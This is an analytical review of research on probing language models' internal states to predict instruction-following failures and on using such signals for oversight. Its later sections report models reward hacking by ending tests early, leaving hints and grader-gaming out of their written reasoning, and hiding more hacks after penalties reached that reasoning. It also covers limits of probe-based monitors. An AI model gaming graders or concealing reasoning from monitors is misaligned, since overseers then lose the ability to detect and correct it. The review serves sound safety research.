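In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) challenged the idea of a general instruction-following signal. They trained probes for nine tasks on three newer models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. Some tasks were mechanical, like writing a sentence with a given number of words or producing valid JSON, a structured data format. Others concerned meaning or style, like writing a positive review or writing formally.

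Rocchetti and Ferrara compared probes for single tasks with a general probe trained on all nine. The general probe's average accuracy was 0.72 on Llama, 0.68 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 on Qwen2.5 0.5B, compared with about 0.76, 0.75 and 0.71 for the single-task probes. However, the general probe beat the topic probe on all three models. Some single-task probes also transferred well, with Llama's topic probe reaching accuracies of 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word-exclusion data. But erasing the information that one task's probe relied on usually did little damage to probes for other tasks, so they argue that models coordinate many separate skills instead of using one mechanism for compliance.

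This largely agrees with Heo's work, although they present it as a challenge. Heo and colleagues had already concluded from the failure on unseen types that a "global" direction for instruction-following may not exist. The two studies reached similar conclusions with different models, tasks and ways of obtaining responses, which makes the conclusion more credible.

Rocchetti and Ferrara's results conflict with the earlier study's mainly on timing. They found that probe accuracy stayed near 0.5 until the response began, then rose quickly to between 0.85 and 0.95. They infer that models monitor compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand. If that were right, the earlier study's pre-response scores would be hard to explain except by instruction type.

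However, the appendix describes a design that could hardly have found a pre-response signal. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of texts from four language models and existing sources, then ran each prompt and text together through the model being probed, so the probed models did not write their own responses during the experiment. Half the texts complied and half did not. To make the failures fluent, they paired a correct response to one request with a different request. For example, a good 20-word sentence became a failed answer to a request for five words.

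Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the state before a response depends only on the prompt. Suppose the instruction is to write five words, and the dataset attaches a five-word sentence to one copy of the prompt and a 20-word sentence to another. The pre-response states are identical, but one is labeled "success" and the other "failure", so any probe must get one of them wrong. Unless some prompts happened to be paired with more successes than others, accuracy had to be about 0.5, regardless of how the model itself would have responded.

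The same design also weakens the claim about monitoring. If a probe reaches 0.9 partway through a text, the model's states contain information about whether the text fits the request. But the model could detect this the way a reader notices that someone else's answer is too long, without checking its own writing.

Yet the balanced labels avoid the earlier study's problem. Each task has equal numbers of successes and failures, so identifying the task doesn't help a probe predict success. A much better test for a pre-response signal than either study's would let each model write its own responses and then balance successes and failures within each instruction type.

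### Forecasts on newer models

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also predicted success from the prompt alone, in mathematics and programming. Their linear probes, trained on states from the end of the prompt, obtained AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.91. The researchers compared the probes with predictors that used only the prompt's words or only its length. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy answers to maths problems, the probe scored 0.84, against 0.64 for the words and 0.61 for the length. These scores are averages over separate maths datasets, so the probe could not have gained simply by distinguishing an easy dataset from a hard one.

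The probe's advantage was smaller in programming. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe scored 0.91 and the word-based predictor 0.86. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the word-based predictor was slightly ahead, scoring 0.83 against the probe's 0.81. A good AUROC can therefore come mostly from information that anyone could get by reading the prompt.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared the probes with human difficulty ratings for competition maths problems. The probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the ratings did, so they reflected that model's own abilities and not just which problems people find hard. This is stronger evidence of model-specific information than the instruction-following study provides. But the researchers did not test whether a probe trained on maths would work on programming, the closest equivalent to an unseen instruction type. They report that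 a general correctness direction, studied by Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and others in 2025, did well on factual questions but scored only about 0.6 to 0.7 on school maths problems.

Forecasting was harder when the model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting went from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the lost information was probably still present in a non-linear form. But a model that reasons at length can also find or correct mistakes after the pre-response state, which a probe of that state can't detect. This seriously limits the method for current models, which often reason for a long time before they answer.

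*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) instead trains a second network to forecast a language model's internal states while it answers. Because answers involve chance, the network predicts a range of possible states as well as an average. Researchers don't have to choose a label such as "followed the instruction" in advance, but they still have to work out what a forecast state indicates about compliance.

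New kinds of instruction are difficult for the language models too. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new checkable constraints and found that most models had overfitted to the small set in existing benchmarks. Training models with rewards from programs that check the constraints improved their performance considerably. A probe trained on familiar benchmark instructions would therefore learn mainly from cases the models had practised, and would be least reliable on unfamiliar instructions, where the models were also more likely to fail.

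## Internal signals compared with what models say, and their use in oversight

An overseer who doesn't trust a probe could ask the model how well it did. Heo and colleagues compared the two options in the confidence study, the second paper from the Apple internship. They give the example of a counselling assistant that must avoid potentially traumatic subjects. If the assistant signals that it may have broken this rule, someone can review the response before the client sees it.

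### Why the existing benchmark misled

The researchers tested a linear probe and six measures that need no training on the four chat models from the instruction-following study. To get a model's stated confidence, they asked it to score a response from 0 to 9. They also asked whether the response (A) followed the instructions or (B) did not, and recorded the probability that the model would answer "A", both on its own and as a share of the total for A and B. The other three measures use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the response. Sequence probability is their product, perplexity corrects for length, and entropy reflects how widely the probabilities are spread over possible next words.

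On IFEval, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, about the same as guessing. Sequence probability reached 0.61 on the larger Llama, probably because it falls with length and failed responses tended to be longer. For example, if a model gives every word a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.35 for ten words and 0.12 for twenty, while the perplexity is 1.11 for both. But length doesn't reliably predict failure, since Mistral's responses to keyword instructions were shorter on average when they failed (249 tokens, or word fragments) than when they succeeded (281).

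IFEval also mixes compliance with the quality of the writing. The smaller Llama gave an average score of 7.42 to good responses that broke the instruction and 7.00 to poor ones that obeyed it. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it asks for an "overall score" for the output, not how sure the model is that the response obeyed the instruction. Heo and colleagues call this score verbalised confidence.

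Comparisons between models were misleading too, because some models' mistakes were easier to spot. When GPT-4 graded how well responses followed the instructions, the gap between successes and failures was 1.11 points for the larger Llama and 0.54 for the smaller one. The larger model could therefore look better at judging itself only because its failures were more obvious.

The new benchmark addresses all three problems. In the controlled version, GPT-4 wrote 429 correct, 411 plainly wrong and 381 subtly wrong responses of roughly similar length. The realistic version has 714 ordinary responses from five models. For both versions, the researchers kept only responses that GPT-4 had rated highly for the underlying task. Every model then judged the same responses.

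One prompt is to write a short résumé for a refinery operator with five years of experience, including the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". The correct response mentions friends at Hanson Chemicals. The subtly wrong one has "colleagues" instead of "friends". The plainly wrong one has neither keyword, but it also gives the operator ten years of experience, so a model could detect a mistake unrelated to the keywords.

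### How the probe compared

The table gives the AUROCs for the probe, stated confidence and whichever of the other five measures did best.

| Responses | Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations | Probe | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Obvious violations | Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Obvious violations | Best other measure | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
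| Natural responses | Probe | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Natural responses | Stated confidence | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Natural responses | Best other measure | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Subtle violations | Probe | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Subtle violations | Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Subtle violations | Best other measure | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The probe was clearly the best measure for obvious violations. For natural responses, sequence probability came close to the probe and did slightly better on the smaller Llama, probably helped by the length difference that this version deliberately keeps.

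The probe's lead on natural responses also depends on very little data. The figures are equally weighted averages over eight categories of instruction, but the category for response language contains only 12 responses. About four of those (30%) were held out for testing, and the probes for three of the models scored a perfect 1.00 on them. Without that category and punctuation, which has 32 responses, the probe's average falls to 0.56 for the larger Llama (compared with 0.61 for sequence probability), 0.58 for Mistral (0.64) and 0.64 for Phi-3 (0.63), and rises slightly to 0.63 for the smaller Llama (0.63). The probe then has almost no advantage over sequence probability.

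No method worked well on subtle violations. Perplexity beat the probe on both Llama models, and the A-or-B question beat the probe on Phi-3. A text search for "friends" would always find the mistake in the résumé example, so the poor scores matter more for instructions that no program can check, such as the counselling rule.

### Whether models know more than they express

Heo and colleagues interpret the probe's advantage as a gap between the information in a model's internal states and what the model can express. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of success and failure, while the model gave its score without such training. A fairer comparison would use the same examples to train the model to report its confidence.

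The 0-to-9 scale may also put stated confidence at a disadvantage because it can produce many ties. If a model rates ten successes and ten failures, and gives every one an 8 except for a 9 to one success and a 7 to one failure, then 81 of the 100 success-failure pairs are ties and the AUROC is only 0.595. A probe's scores are much finer, so ties are rare. The A-or-B question also gives fine-grained scores without training, and its AUROC on Phi-3 was 0.72 for obvious violations, about halfway between stated confidence and the probe.

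It is also doubtful that the new benchmark measures self-knowledge. GPT-4 wrote the controlled responses and five models wrote the realistic ones, so each model was mostly grading text it had not written. A probe might do just as well with the internal states of a different model reading the same text, in which case the useful information would be in the text. In the controlled version, GPT-4 was also told to ignore the instruction when writing the bad responses, so a trained probe could pick up on signs of deliberate error that are absent from natural failures.

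For punctuation instructions, the models' stated confidence was often a better signal than the probe. The four models followed these instructions in only 10% to 24% of cases, yet their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.73 for obvious violations. The probe scored 0.48 to 0.67 and did worse than stated confidence on three of the four models. Heo and colleagues suggest that models may recognise these failures but struggle to avoid them because nearly all their training text has normal punctuation. This result is an exception to any general claim that internal states hold more information than models express.

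A model may not have a single level of confidence. "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" can both follow an instruction while having different meanings. A method that measures uncertainty by how much the meaning varies between answers would wrongly treat this as doubt about compliance. Moreno Cencerrado's correctness direction performed weakly on school maths, and Rocchetti and Ferrara found largely separate instruction-following signals. These results also suggest that models represent several kinds of uncertainty. However, probes can also fail to transfer because they have learned quirks of their training data, so the results don't establish how many kinds there are.

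### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer more to read than a score from 0 to 9. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second language model read the reasoning of coding models to look for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a good grade in training. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of cases in which the model cheated by ending the tests early, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

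But the reasoning often leaves things out. Naru News also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, the blogger akulakov discusses a 2026 example from the safety document that Anthropic published with that model. A tool that translates internal states into words produced phrases such as "the grader likely checks Open XML restrictions", but the written reasoning mentioned nothing like this. If the tool translated the states faithfully, the internal signal was more informative here than the model's words.

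Training can make these omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. During it, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

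Features of the model's solutions that suggested hacking also became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the mentions would have seen a small improvement even though hacking had become more common.

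Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty likely caused the model to stop mentioning it, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

The heatmaps that Heo and colleagues manipulated in 2019 had stopped being good evidence in much the same way. In both cases, training rewarded a more innocent-looking explanation without ensuring that the behaviour was innocent. But a classifier doesn't use its heatmap, which software computes after it has answered, while a language model does use its written reasoning, because each new word depends on the words before it. Penalising the reasoning can therefore change what the model does as well as what it discloses, and a model that needs to work through a hard problem in writing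 may have trouble leaving out the important steps.

Training can also make written reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own final output. The reward uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the model isn't trained against the system that will later check it. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. The method also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. Still, reasoning can predict an answer well without disclosing why the model chose it. A model influenced by a hint could write a detailed argument for the hinted answer and never mention the hint.

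### Probes on deployed models

Google also runs probes on versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read internal states that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes when processing a prompt, so running them costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a second language model for the same job.

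An ordinary linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attack requests and 99% of those in very long prompts. This probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short request has little effect on the result for a long prompt. If ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which is 5 here. The real version also learns how much weight to give each token. It missed 3% of the attack requests in long prompts, even though its training data contained no long prompts, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

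It was hard to catch attacks in long prompts without also flagging ordinary requests. One probe design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every attack request in the long prompts but flagged 82% of the ordinary ones. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. The preferred probe still missed 26% of conversations that became malicious over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 14%. Internal monitors can also fail when people deliberately try to evade them.

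Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when attacks are rare. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught about 91% of short attack requests. In a million ordinary prompts and 100 attack requests, it would flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts and 91 attacks, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe alone for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. Referring 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

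These probes detect an attack request that is already in the prompt, which is easier than the task in Heo's instruction-following study, where probes have to predict what the model will do before it responds. The success with Gemini shows that internal states can be used to classify a model's input with little compute, but it is much weaker evidence that they can be used to predict the model's behavior.

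### The debate over interpretability as a basis for safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for relying heavily on interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that developers can't rule out dangers such as deception without understanding how their models work, and that a model's behaviour may not reveal these dangers. He compared the goal to a brain scan that could find a wide range of problems, including ones nobody had thought to look for, and hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027.

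Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and is a co-author of the Gemini probe paper, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, so failing to find deception is weak evidence of its absence. Nanda doesn't expect methods that study only behaviour to provide certainty either, and recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why the team had turned to problems that let it test its methods on today's models. One influential example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

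Nanda and Amodei disagree mainly about how much assurance interpretability can provide. The Gemini probes fit Nanda's approach well because they target one known danger, their error rates are measurable, and a second monitor can catch some of their mistakes. They can't do what Amodei hopes for, because a probe finds only the property that someone has labelled in its training data. The internal phrases about a grader in Claude Mythos Preview are closer to Amodei's goal, since the tool put the model's states into words without needing a label for that problem. But to use such a tool to certify that a model is safe, developers would also need to know how often it misses problems.
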